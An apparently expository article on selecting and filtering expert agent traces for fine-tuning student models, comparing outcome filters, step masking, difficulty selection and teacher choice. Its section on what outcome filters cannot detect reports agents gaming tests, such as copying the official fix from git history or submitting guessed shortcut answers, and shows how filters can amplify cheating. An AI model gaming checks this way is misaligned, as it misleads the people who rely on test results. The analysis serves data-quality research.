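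A step filter can deal with those mistakes by masking the bad step from the loss. The step stays in the trace as context, so the student can still learn the expert's next action, which is often the recovery. *SWE-Lego* (2026) does this for software agents, using a simple text pattern to find error messages from the terminal and masking the response that caused each one. It exempts errors that arise from reproducing a bug or running tests, presumably because a failing test is often what the expert wanted to see. The masking improved performance by over 2 points.

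Other projects use a language model as the grader. *WebSTAR* (2025) started from 13,338 successful traces of computer use, had OpenAI's o4-mini grade the individual steps, and trained only on the good ones. This left about half of the training data and gave consistently better results than training on every step of the same traces. *Iris* filters less, masking at most 10% of the turns in any trace. If one turn in five were wrong, at least 11% of the turns left to train on would still be wrong.

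Graders make mistakes too. Suppose 20 of 100 steps are wrong, and a grader masks 15 of those along with 8 right ones. The error rate among the remaining 72 right and 5 wrong steps is 6.5%, down from 20%, but a tenth of the right steps are lost. The filtering is still worthwhile unless the steps masked by mistake are unusual ones that the student has few other chances to learn.

*VeriGraph* (2026) combines the two kinds of filter for data-analysis agents. It drops traces with poor final answers but deliberately keeps a small fraction in which the expert made a local mistake and then fixed or bypassed it. It then splits these traces into single-step training examples and discards any example whose target action produced an error, so the student trains on the recoveries but not on the errors.

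A difficulty filter selects tasks, usually by how often an expert solves them. It can discard a correct trace because the task was too easy for the model to learn anything from it.

### A step verifier without a student

Huh and colleagues filtered steps while producing their image-tool traces. If their GPT-4o verifier grades a step below a threshold, the expert tries it again. After a maximum number of attempts, the pipeline accepts the step anyway. They compared three thresholds on 100 images.

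| Threshold | Mean quality score | Standard error | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 6.51 | 0.054 | 74% |
| 4 | 7.50 | 0.056 | 74% |
| 5 | 7.65 | 0.028 | 74% |

The quality score rose by 17%, but the verifier assigns that score, and rejecting low-scoring steps raises the average almost by definition. The verifier is also the same model as the expert, so the two may miss the same errors. The verifier's instructions put the most weight on gathering the best available information, so a high score may partly reflect thoroughness.

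The share of correct answers did not change. Huh and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which the questions are so simple that different lines of reasoning reach the same answer. But even at the strict threshold, 26% of the traces kept ended in a wrong answer, so there was room to improve. An outcome filter would have removed all of those traces.

They also say that noisy or suboptimal actions can significantly degrade the learned policy. The two-action example makes this plausible, but they didn't train a student on the traces, so their experiment didn't test it.

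### Students trained only on successes

Three groups fine-tuned student models on all of an expert's traces and, separately, on only the successful ones. Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CLI-Universe*, generated command-line tasks and trained Qwen3-32B on Kimi-K2.6's traces. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, trained Llama 3 8B for WebShop, a simulated shop, using mostly GPT-4 traces, and for ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-World*, used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the expert on another set of generated command-line tasks.

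| Test | Student | All traces | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Hua and colleagues) | 32B | 28.2% (10,000 traces) | 33.4% (6,000) |
| WebShop, large set (Lan and colleagues) | 8B | 37.2% (11,338) | 46.4% (4,106) |
| WebShop, small set (Lan and colleagues) | 8B | 39.6% (2,835) | 39.6% (1,045) |
| ScienceWorld (Lan and colleagues) | 8B | 53.0% (2,120) | 61.0% (1,489) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Cheng and colleagues) | 8B | 15.7% (5,700) | 10.1% (2,300) |
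| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Cheng and colleagues) | 14B | 21.3% (5,700) | 15.7% (2,300) |

The WebShop results fit the mixture account well. GPT-4 succeeded in 35.6% of attempts, and students that cloned all of its traces came close to that rate, at 37.2% and 39.6%. Quadrupling the number of unfiltered traces brought no improvement. Cloning only the successful traces from the large set raised the student's success rate to 46.4%, well above GPT-4's.

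Hua and colleagues gained 5.2 points despite losing 40% of the data. Their test has 89 tasks with four attempts at each. The gain is at least 1.5 standard errors if we count only the chance variation in those attempts, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, reached the same conclusion for agents that improve machine-learning code. Each task comes with a working baseline and a numerical score. Students trained only on traces that beat the baseline did better than those trained on unfiltered traces or on traces selected by their score relative to other attempts at the same task. Training on complete traces also worked better than training on a larger set that included overlong traces cut short.

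*Terminal-World* is the exception. A filter can affect results both by selecting better traces and by changing the amount of data, and Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) included a control in *Dockerless* to separate the two effects. They had 16,000 attempts at fixing software bugs, collected in an environment where the projects' own tests could not run. In place of tests, they trained a verifier that receives the bug report, a known correct fix and the candidate fix. It generates two to four questions about the code, uses sub-agents to search the repository for answers, and estimates the probability that the candidate fix is correct. They kept the 4,000 highest-scoring attempts and used them to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B.

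| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| All 16,000 attempts | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| Random 4,000 | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| Top 4,000 by the verifier | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| 4,000 from runs with full test environments | 60.0% | 48.3% | 33.9% |

The verifier's selection beat a random selection of the same size by 2.4 to 3.4 points across three benchmarks. The gain on any single benchmark could be chance, but the verifier's selection did better on all three. Given one correct and one incorrect fix, the verifier scored the correct one higher 81% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 72% of the time on a second, multilingual benchmark. A filter that makes such mistakes can still be useful, as the arithmetic of the imperfect grader suggests.

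Training on the random quarter worked about as well as training on the full pool, so the amount of data hardly mattered here. This student model could already fix most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified before fine-tuning, and unfiltered traces evidently added little.

### Why *Terminal-World* lost accuracy

Cheng and colleagues ran two more versions of their experiment. One used 2,300 traces chosen at random, the same as the number of successful traces. The other used all the traces but reversed the sign of the loss on the failed ones, so that training made every action in them less likely.

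| Training data | 8B, tasks solved out of 89 | 14B, tasks solved out of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,700 traces | 14 (15.7%) | 19 (21.3%) |
| Random 2,300 | 11 (12.4%) | 16 (18.0%) |
| The 2,300 successes | 9 (10.1%) | 14 (15.7%) |
| All 5,700, with failures penalised | 8 (9.0%) | 13 (14.6%) |

*Amount of data* accounts for more than half of the loss. Removing 3,400 traces at random reduced the number of tasks solved by three at each size, while removing the failures reduced it by five. The earlier bounds give a reason to expect this in small datasets. Under their assumptions, adding traces shrinks the error from having few of them but not the error from copying a mixture of good and bad actions. Nearly any trace therefore helps at first, and the quality of the mixture matters more as the dataset grows. On WebShop, filtering likewise gained 9 points when it left 4,106 successes and nothing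 when it left 1,045. But on ScienceWorld it gained 8 points with only 1,489 successes left, perhaps because it had removed just 30% of the traces.

That leaves a gap of two tasks out of 89 between the successes and the random sample. A gap this small could easily be chance, although it is the same at both student sizes and is two or three tasks when the models get three attempts.

*Task coverage* could explain it. The dataset has one trace per task, so the outcome filter removed 60% of the tasks, and harder tasks were more likely to be removed. If an expert solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, 90% of the successful traces come from easy tasks. Lan and colleagues raise this problem with WebShop, where 65% of the training tasks had no successful demonstration, but their filter still helped. The filter of Cai and colleagues also helped, even though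 their expert, GPT-5, never beat the baseline on 35% of the tasks. Coverage may matter more for command-line work, because WebShop's tasks all follow much the same pattern of searching, comparing and buying.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest that failed traces contain more recovery steps. This is reasonable, but they did not separate the effect of recovery steps from the effect of coverage. A direct test would compare traces with and without recoveries on the same tasks.

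Student size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Filtering helped the 32B student and hurt the 8B and 14B students, but it also helped Lan and colleagues' 8B student and Zeng and colleagues' 9B student. The student's starting level doesn't explain it either, since Qwen3-32B solved only 3.4% of Terminal-Bench tasks before training, about as few as the smaller Qwen3 models.

The strongest objection to the claim that models learn from failed traces is that many of those traces may have succeeded. Cheng and colleagues used four language models to check whether 300 traces labeled as failures had completed the task. A majority of the models classified the task as completed in 67.7% of the traces (95% confidence interval 62.2% to 72.8%). If that is right, about 2,300 of the 3,400 discarded traces were successes, as many as the filter kept. The experiment would then mostly compare a set of successful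 traces with a set twice as large.

Such errors are possible because their pipeline does not check that a correct solution would pass the tests. A language model writes the tests from the task description, and the pipeline checks that they run and that they fail before any work has started. Hua and colleagues accept a task only if its tests fail at first and pass after a reference solution. They also ran their test-writing method on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, and the official solutions passed the new tests on 91% of the tasks they sampled. Cleaner labels could therefore plausibly explain why the same kind of filter helped in one project and hurt in the other. But the four judges only read the traces, and a confident closing message may have persuaded them that a task was complete when it was not.

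### Using failed traces without copying their mistakes

Penalising whole failed traces gave the worst scores of all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the many correct steps in those traces, which the sign-reversed loss makes less likely along with the wrong ones. The reversed loss also has no minimum, and its push against a token grows as the token becomes less likely, whereas the ordinary loss pulls less as a token becomes more likely.

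Negative-aware training is a gentler method that keeps the failed traces but labels them as incorrect in the prompt. In tests by Lan and colleagues, it scored 37.2% and 40.4% on the two WebShop sets and 54.0% on ScienceWorld. Cloning every trace gave almost the same scores, so the label apparently did little to keep bad actions out of the student's normal behaviour.

Their own method tries to find the good actions inside failed traces. In one example, GPT-3.5 was shopping for a wall lamp, clicked on a table lamp by mistake, noticed, and went back to search again. The attempt contains a mistake followed by a useful recovery. To locate such stretches automatically, the method works as follows:

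1. Clone the expert's successful traces to get a first student.
2. Take up to five evenly spaced states from each expert trace, set the environment to each of them, and let the student continue from there.
3. If the student now succeeds at a task it could not solve from the beginning, add the expert's actions up to that state, and the student's own actions after it, to the training data.
4. If the student succeeds from one of these states but fails from the next, assume that the expert did something harmful in between. If a later state leads to success, train on the actions that got out of the trouble, and mask everything before them.

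| Method | WebShop, large set | WebShop, small set | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert's successes | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| Also cloning the student's own successes, six attempts per task | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| Also using states from the expert's traces | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |
| The same, with added traces from GPT-3.5 | 62.0% | 50.0% | not tested |

The methods in the second and third rows both run six attempts per task in each round, so the gain of about 5 to 6 points comes from where the attempts start. Adding traces from GPT-3.5 helped further, even though it succeeds in only 23.2% of WebShop tasks, because the method takes only the useful parts of the traces.

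This method requires restoring the environment to any recorded state and running the student from there, so a fixed file of traces is no longer enough. Restoring the state is easy in a simulated shop but usually not on a live website.

*FailForge* (2026) argues that individual bad steps are hard to identify in large software projects, where feedback comes only at the end and an early decision may cause problems much later. It instead turns tasks where every attempt failed into additional training data.

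Another option is to supply the action that the expert should have taken. For *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a general language model, a preliminary model searches failed traces for decisions that tend to go wrong. The developers then create related examples and obtain a corrected action or continuation for the history up to that decision. *GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains agents to analyse satellite and map data after disasters, replaces each wrong action with one that passes its checks in the same state. Both methods resemble DAgger, since they pair a state that a flawed policy reached with a good label. This keeps the state in the training data without teaching the model to copy the mistake made there.

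### Choosing tasks by difficulty

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, tested filtering by difficulty separately from filtering by correctness. Two teacher models made between 3 and 12 attempts at each of nearly 28,000 software bugs. The researchers discarded attempts that failed, ran too long or contained malformed commands. They then kept only traces for bugs that the teachers had solved in some attempts but not all. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified after training on these traces, compared with 54.2% after training on a random sample of all the correct traces.

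Both training sets contained only correct traces, so neither included bugs that the teachers never solved. In effect, the filter removed bugs that the teachers always solved. In R2E-Gym, one source of bugs, the filters kept only 2,462 of 18,398 successful traces. Students trained on the filtered set solved 18 more of the 500 test tasks, which is suggestive evidence that filtering helps. They took about the same number of steps as students trained without the filter, so longer attempts don't explain the gain.

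Keeping only successful traces tilts a dataset towards easy tasks and so can weaken its coverage of hard ones, but dropping the easiest tasks counteracts this. GRPO makes a similar selection automatically, because a group of attempts that all earn the same reward provides no learning signal. In cloning, an easy trace still contributes to the loss, but it may only train the student on what it can already do.

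Hua and colleagues define difficulty differently. Their pipeline writes a private hint for each task and keeps the task only if the expert succeeds with the hint and a separate attempt without it fails. This guarantees that the task isn't trivial, but it also means that every trace relies on information the student will never see, which should in theory make the expert harder to copy. The final score was still good, though they did not test what removing this filter would do.

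Cheng and colleagues gave step-by-step guidelines to their expert and deleted them from the traces before training. The guidelines raised the expert's success rate on 500 tasks from 27.6% to 39.6%. Leaving them in the training text lowered the student's score by two tasks at each size, since the student can learn to follow instructions that it won't have during the test.

### What an outcome filter cannot detect

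The formula for outcome filters scales each action's frequency according to its effect on success, so a habit with no effect stays as common as before. For example, an expert that overwrites files without making a backup would pass most tests, and so would a student that copied it.

Cheating is a worse problem for a filter that keeps only passing traces, because cheating makes a trace more likely to pass. Suppose an expert cheats in 5% of its attempts at a hard task and always passes the tests when it does, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 5 dishonest and 19 honest ones pass, so the filter raises the share of cheating from 5% to about 21%. On an easy task, where honest attempts pass 90% of the time, the share would barely change. Dropping the easy tasks would therefore raise the share of cheating further.

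In software tasks, the repository's history may contain the official fix, which an agent can read with a single command. If the agent copies it, the patch is correct and passes the unit tests. It would also pass Zeng and colleagues' verifier, which examines the patch but not the steps that produced it. A grader that reads the whole trace could notice the command if instructed to look for it. Song and colleagues prevent the problem by blocking `git log` and `git show` both while collecting traces and during reinforcement learning.

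Other shortcuts are harder to block. Cheng and colleagues describe two attempts by their trained 32B model. In one, it had to work out what text a file of 3D-printer movements would produce. It searched the file's comments for the word "emboss" and submitted "Embossed text". In the other, it had to fix a document's layout using only words from a list of permitted synonyms, but it shortened the text with other words. Both attempts failed the tests. But a test that only checked for layout warnings would have passed the second attempt, and an outcome filter would then have kept it as a demonstration for the next student model.

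Successful traces can also contain violations that the expert later made up for. *GeoDisaster* argues that imitating such traces teaches a student to tolerate violations, which causes failures in unfamiliar situations. The work on expert corrections for software agents gives this some support, since training students on their own passing attempts often lowered their performance.

Hua and colleagues trained their successful student model only on traces that passed every test, yet 23% of its failures came from repeating the same step, compared with at most 7% for four stronger models. The student may have copied the repetition from its teacher, or it may repeat steps because it has reached states that no successful trace contains. Only the first explanation would call for a better filter.

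## Matching the expert to the student

Someone has to choose an expert before filtering its traces. In two large sets of experiments on command-line agents, the model with the highest score on the tasks was the worst teacher of those compared, even though it would seem the natural choice. Part of the reason seems to be what the expert does before it changes anything, and another part may be how its text compares with what the student would have written.

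### The strongest agent was the weakest teacher

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared four experts on identical tasks. They turned questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into 15,389 command-line tasks, each with automatic tests that a reference solution passes. All four experts used the same harness, whose only tool is a terminal. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B separately on each expert's traces from about 8,100 tasks that all four had solved. The scores below are pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the students' scores are averages over three trials. A turn is one step, in which the model writes and the terminal responds.

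| Expert | Expert's own score | Turns per trace | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude was by far the best agent but produced the worst students at both sizes, while DeepSeek was the worst agent and produced the best students. The gap between their students is about five points, or four to five tasks out of 89. Counting only chance variation in the attempts, this gap is at least 1.5 standard errors for the larger student and 2 for the smaller. This is decent evidence that a strong agent can be a poor teacher, but much weaker evidence for the exact order of the four teachers.

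The design also removes the main advantage of a strong expert, its ability to supply traces for tasks that weaker experts fail. The advantage would have been small here, because Claude solved 88.7% of the tasks and DeepSeek about 84%, but it could be large on harder ones. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the tasks and their reference solutions, which may have made the tasks unusually easy for it and its traces unusually short.

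### Length, errors and inspection

DeepSeek's traces were nearly twice as long as Claude's, so its students had more steps to learn from, including more mistakes and recoveries. Yang, Tao and colleagues tested whether this explained the result. They ran DeepSeek five times on each of 1,100 hard tasks and compared its shortest successful traces with its longest. The longest averaged 12.2 turns, including 3.8 with errors, compared with 8.9 and 2.7 for the shortest. The 32B student scored 12.7% after training on the longest traces and 13.9% after training on the shortest. This difference of one task is too small to show that longer traces do harm, but it gives no sign that they help.

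They then kept only the 1,700 tasks on which no expert's trace contained an error message. DeepSeek remained the best teacher. The 32B student scored 19.1% when trained on its traces, compared with 15.4% for GLM-5, 11.2% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 10.5% for Claude. So recoveries from visible errors can't explain DeepSeek's lead. The amount of training text is also an unlikely explanation, because these DeepSeek traces contain about 9,200 turns, less than a third of the number in Claude's full set, and the student trained on them still did better than the one trained on Claude's full set.

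The researchers' own explanation is that DeepSeek looks before it acts. They measure this with the *Targeted Observation Ratio* (TOR). Let $I$ be the commands in a trace that only inspect something, such as listing a folder or reading a file, and $W$ the commands that do work, such as editing a file or running a script. Then

$$\text{TOR}=\frac{\big|\{w\in W:\ \text{some } i\in I \text{ comes before } w \text{ and inspects a related path}\}\big|}{|W|}.$$

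For example, suppose an agent lists the folder `src`, reads `src/utils.py`, edits that file, creates another file in `src`, and runs a script elsewhere without having read it. Earlier inspections support two of its three working commands, so the ratio is 67%. The experts' actual ratios are far lower, at 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek. Ranking the experts by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the scores of their 32B students, while ranking them by number of turns does not. But with four experts, any measure has a 1 in 24 chance of producing the right order by luck.

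Comparisons between traces from the same expert are more convincing. The researchers assembled three sets of 1,100 successful traces from DeepSeek's attempts at the hard tasks, with high, random and low ratios. All three sets covered the same tasks. Trained on these sets, the 32B student scored 14.6%, 13.8% and 11.8% respectively.

They also extended the usual loss mask to the agent's own inspection commands. The student could still read turns that contained only inspection, including what the expert had found, but it was no longer trained to produce them. The 32B student fell from 20.6% to 13.8% and the 8B student from 10.5% to 3.8%.

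That mask removes about 40% of the turns from the loss, so some of the drop may come from the student having less to learn from. A second version controls for this by masking the same number of turns in each condition. Masking half of the inspections that related to a later command lowered the 32B student to about 17.4% (the paper gives both 17.2% and 17.6%). Masking as many unrelated inspections lowered it only to 19.7%, and masking the same number at random lowered it to 19.1%. The effect is in the predicted direction, but the gap is only about two tasks.

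In the most persuasive test, the researchers told Claude to inspect the environment as thoroughly as possible before writing or changing anything, then collected new traces for the same tasks. Claude's ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the 32B student's score rose by four points to 19.5%, matching GLM-5's student. Claude also solved more of the tasks, 95.4% instead of 88.7%. The instruction may have changed other things about the traces, such as their length. Still, someone who already pays for a strong expert could try this before switching to a weaker one.

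Failed attempts can also show a habit of inspection. After training on 2,500 failed DeepSeek traces, the 32B student scored 16.1%, about the same as after training on 8,100 successful Claude traces. The 8B student scored only 3.5%, so this is not a general argument against filtering traces for success.

### Teachers, turns and tasks in OpenThoughts-Agent

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 100 experiments from an open project called OpenThoughts-Agent. Each experiment varied one choice in how a dataset was made and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 traces. The table gives the students' average score on three tests: 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, 100 terminal tasks chosen to cover a range of difficulty, and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The rest of the recipe differs between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

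| What varied | Options | Worst average | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | 95 | 2.0% | 18.8% |
| Teacher | 5 | 11.9% | 18.6% |
| Selection of tasks within the mix | 5 | 14.1% | 17.4% |
| Filter on finished traces | 3 | 17.1% | 19.9% |

The teacher comparison agrees with the matched-task study. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five experts on these benchmarks, but its students were clearly the worst. The students of the other four averaged between 16.5% and 18.6%. Raoof and colleagues name a compressed version of GLM-4.7 as the best teacher, based on a score that puts the three tests on a common scale. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 scored so close to it that the ranking means little.

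Missing reasoning may also explain why Claude and GPT-5.3-Codex did badly as teachers. Anthropic and OpenAI generally hide or summarise their models' raw reasoning, so these traces may leave out much of the thinking behind each command.

The best filter on finished traces kept only those with at least five turns. It did better than dropping attempts that ran out of time (18.4%) or traces written by sub-agents (17.1%), and the benefit remained when the researchers matched the number of training tokens. The filter and the test of DeepSeek's shortest and longest traces compare different ranges of length, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Even DeepSeek's shortest traces for the hard tasks averaged 8.9 turns, whereas the filter removes traces with four turns or fewer. The filter also removes easy tasks, while the DeepSeek test held the tasks fixed. A trace of two or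 three turns probably leaves little room for inspecting and checking, and once there is enough room, more turns may add nothing. Claude's traces averaged 3.8 turns, which is below the cut-off.

The source of the tasks made the largest difference. Synthetic bug-fixing tasks from a dataset called SWE-Smith came first, and operating-system tasks from an older dataset, AgentTuning, came last. Results varied more across sources than across teachers partly because the researchers tried 95 sources and only five teachers. If sources and teachers varied equally and followed a bell curve, the range across 95 sources would be about twice the range across five teachers. The observed range was 2.5 times as wide. Choosing among sources therefore offers more to gain than choosing among teachers, mostly because there are so many more sources.

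Comparisons with a fixed teacher confirm that the choice of tasks affects the student's score. Yang, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 15,000 DeepSeek-V3.2 traces from their Stack Overflow tasks and reached 24.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Three samples of the same size, taken from another project's DeepSeek-V3.2 traces (Nemotron-Terminal), gave 17.2%, 17.9% and 19.9%. Changing the teacher can matter less than changing the tasks. In *CLI-Universe*, replacing Kimi-K2.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher on the same tasks lowered the student's score only from 33.4% to 31.2%. When students were each trained on 6,000 traces from one of three projects, their scores ranged from 18.0% to 33.4%, although the datasets differed in more than their tasks.

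The best source of tasks also depends on the test. In the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, a model trained on SWE-Smith's tasks scored 32.3% on the software bugs but 6.4% on Terminal-Bench. A model trained on questions from Super User, a forum about everyday computer problems, scored 13.3% and 10.9%. Training on a mixture of the four best sources gave 29.3% and 8.2%, at least three-quarters of the higher of those two models' scores on each test.

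Selecting harder tasks within the mix may also help. Choosing the tasks to which GPT-5 wrote its longest responses gave an average of 17.4%, against 14.1% for a random choice. But choosing those with its shortest responses gave 16.0%, also better than random, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

With larger datasets, a lack of task variety limited further gains. Adding more traces for the same tasks brought no clear gain between 31,600 and 100,000 traces. One of the four sources, a forum about the Tezos blockchain, had only 997 distinct questions. When the researchers had a language model rewrite these into more than 21,000 variants, scores continued to rise up to 100,000 traces.

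### Too familiar and too strange

In the matched-task study, Qwen3-32B learned the most from DeepSeek's traces, which were also the hardest for it to imitate. At the end of training, its loss was 0.183 on those traces and between 0.063 and 0.070 on those of the other three experts. Yang, Tao and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's habits were the furthest from the student's own, which left more to learn. But the loss also includes the expert's entropy, so it would be higher for an expert that words the same plan in many different ways, even if that expert had nothing new to teach.

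In principle, a trace can be unhelpful if the student finds it either too likely or too unlikely. Tokens to which the student already assigns high probability produce small gradients, so training on a very likely trace barely changes the student. A very unlikely trace produces large gradients on nearly every token, but the student has to change a great deal before it could write anything similar. It may copy the expert's phrasing without the knowledge behind it, or mix its own habits with the expert's and reach states that neither the student nor the expert handles well.

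Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied this for mathematics in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had 11 teacher models write solutions to 5,000 problems, then trained each of five student models on each teacher's solutions. A teacher's own score correlated only weakly with its students' scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.23, and its size had almost no correlation with them (0.01). A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Four of the five students scored higher when trained on solutions from a 4-billion-parameter teacher than on solutions from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, though one of the four did so by only 0.1 points.

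The average loss under the untrained student didn't settle the matter either. These are some of the results for Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Teacher | Average loss per token before training | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7% |

The best teachers are in the middle. The most familiar traces are mediocre and the strangest ones are worst.

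### The Rank-Surprisal Ratio

Yang, Lai and colleagues looked for a single number that would identify traces in the useful middle between familiar and foreign to the student. They compared two properties of each token in a trace. Its *surprisal* is its negative log-likelihood under the student before training. Its *rank* is its position in the student's list of possible next tokens, where the most likely token has rank 1. An unlikely token can still rank near the top if the student is unsure and spreads its probability over several options. Such a token differs from what the student would usually write but isn't foreign to it.

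For a trace $x$ with tokens $k=1,2,\dots$, surprisals $s_k$ and ranks $r_k$, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio is

$$\text{RSR}(x)=\frac{\sum_k\min(r_k,100)}{\sum_k s_k},$$

and lower is better. Here are three invented traces of three tokens each.

| Trace | Student's probabilities | Ranks | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.43 | 6.9 |
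| Unusual but plausible | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 3.73 | 1.6 |
| Strange | 0.3, 0.01, 0.002 | 2, 12, 60 | 74 | 12.02 | 6.2 |

The familiar trace does badly because it has almost no surprisal, and the strange one does badly because its ranks grow much faster than its surprisals. Choosing the trace with the lowest loss would have selected the familiar one.

The ratio divides one sum by another so that a few tokens with probabilities near 1 don't dominate it, as they would an average of individual ratios. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.999999, the token's rank is 1 and its surprisal is about 0.000001, so its individual ratio is a million. Weighting each token's ratio by its surprisal gives the formula above, since $\sum_k s_k(r_k/s_k)=\sum_k r_k$. The cap of 100 keeps a few very unlikely tokens, whose ranks can run to tens of thousands, from dominating the result.

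Across the 11 teachers, the ratio's rank correlation with the students' final scores averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.82 for every student. Average surprisal alone reached 0.49, and average rank alone reached 0.59. However, the correlation is sensitive to the cap. Lowering the cap from 100 to 50 reduced the correlation to 0.70, and raising it to 500 gave 0.82. There is also no theory explaining why this particular ratio should work.

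A better test of the ratio is to select training data with it. For each problem, the researchers had 33 candidate solutions, three from each teacher, and kept the one with the lowest ratio. Qwen-3-14B scored 78.6% after training on these, compared with 70.2% for random choices and 73.4% for the solutions with the lowest surprisal. All five students scored 6 to 8 points higher than with random choices, and four of them beat the best result from any single teacher. The ratio can also help to choose a teacher from a small number of traces. With 200 traces from each of six candidates, the two teachers it ranked highest for each student led to an average score of 48.3%, compared with 48.7% for the two best possible choices.

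### What the likeliest traces leave out

Why not just train on whatever the student finds easiest to imitate? Yu and colleagues tested that rule as part of their work on LARK, the method that estimates how quickly a student would learn from a trace. Their starting point is an identity. If training follows the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ in very small steps, then over time $s$ the loss falls at the rate

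$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}=\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2=\rho\,\mathcal{L},\qquad\text{where}\qquad\rho=\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2}{\mathcal{L}}.$$

A larger $\rho$ means that a larger fraction of the remaining loss disappears in each unit of time. LARK estimates a rate $\rho_k$ for each candidate trace $k$ and combines it with the trace's loss $\ell_k$ into the score

$$g_k=\frac{\ell_k}{\sum_i\ell_i}\,\big(2\rho_k-\bar\rho\big),$$

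where $\bar\rho$ is the average rate, weighted by loss. Of two traces with the same reasonably high rate, the one with the *higher* loss therefore gets the better score.

They again chose one of 33 solutions to each of 5,000 mathematics problems. A test problem counted as solved if any of five attempts contained the right answer.

| Rule for choosing the trace | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
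|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.4% | 21.0% | 32.8% |
| Highest average probability | 46.4% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Lowest Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 50.9% | 22.5% | 32.4% |
| LARK | 58.0% | 26.3% | 41.1% |

Choosing the traces that were most likely under the student model was no better than choosing at random, and for Llama it was much worse. The traces that LARK chose for Qwen-2.5-7B had an average token probability of 0.28 under that model, compared with 0.45 over all candidates. Where the student predicted wrongly, it concentrated probability on a few alternatives instead of scattering it across the vocabulary. A rule that minimises loss would tend to discard these traces.

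The Rank-Surprisal Ratio also did poorly in the table, barely beating random selection for two students and falling slightly behind it for the third. The studies disagree about individual teachers as well. Yu and colleagues found that the two GPT-OSS models were among the best teachers for Qwen-2.5-7B on one competition benchmark, while Yang, Lai and colleagues found them among the worst for the same student over four benchmarks. Different scoring may explain some of this disagreement. Unfamiliar traces could make a student's attempts more varied, which helps when only one of five has to succeed, but neither study tested this. Variety also matters for later reinforcement learning.

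*From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does support choosing teachers with low loss. They ask each candidate teacher to rephrase some problems and measure the untrained student's loss on up to 100 tokens of each rephrasing. In their experiments on mathematics, teachers with a lower loss produced better students. They argue that a student's capacity should go towards learning the solution rather than adapting to unfamiliar phrasing. For a given teacher, however, they discard the problems with the lowest loss in order to keep the difficult ones. They measure this loss on a deliberately perturbed copy of the student, because the original's loss doesn't track difficulty well. Their method therefore favours familiar wording and difficult content, whereas the average loss over a whole trace can't distinguish unfamiliar wording from difficult content.

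It also matters which part of the trace is used to measure likelihood. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) had a teacher write several corrections of a student's failed solution, each continuing from just before the first mistake. Among the corrections that reached the right answer, they chose the one whose first eight sentences after that point were most likely under the student model. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.0% on five mathematics benchmarks with this rule, 77.3% when they scored the entire correction, and 76.6% when they chose a correct one at random. Later sentences follow from a context that is already right, so they are likely in nearly any correction, and including them makes the corrections harder to tell apart.

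Choosing the correction most likely under the student probably helps here because the student has just failed at this point. Every candidate therefore contains something it needs to learn, and the most likely candidate is the one it could most easily have written itself. This choice still contributed less to the gain than adapting the teacher's instructions to the kind of mistake the student makes. When Zhu and colleagues removed that adaptation, the average fell to 72.9%.

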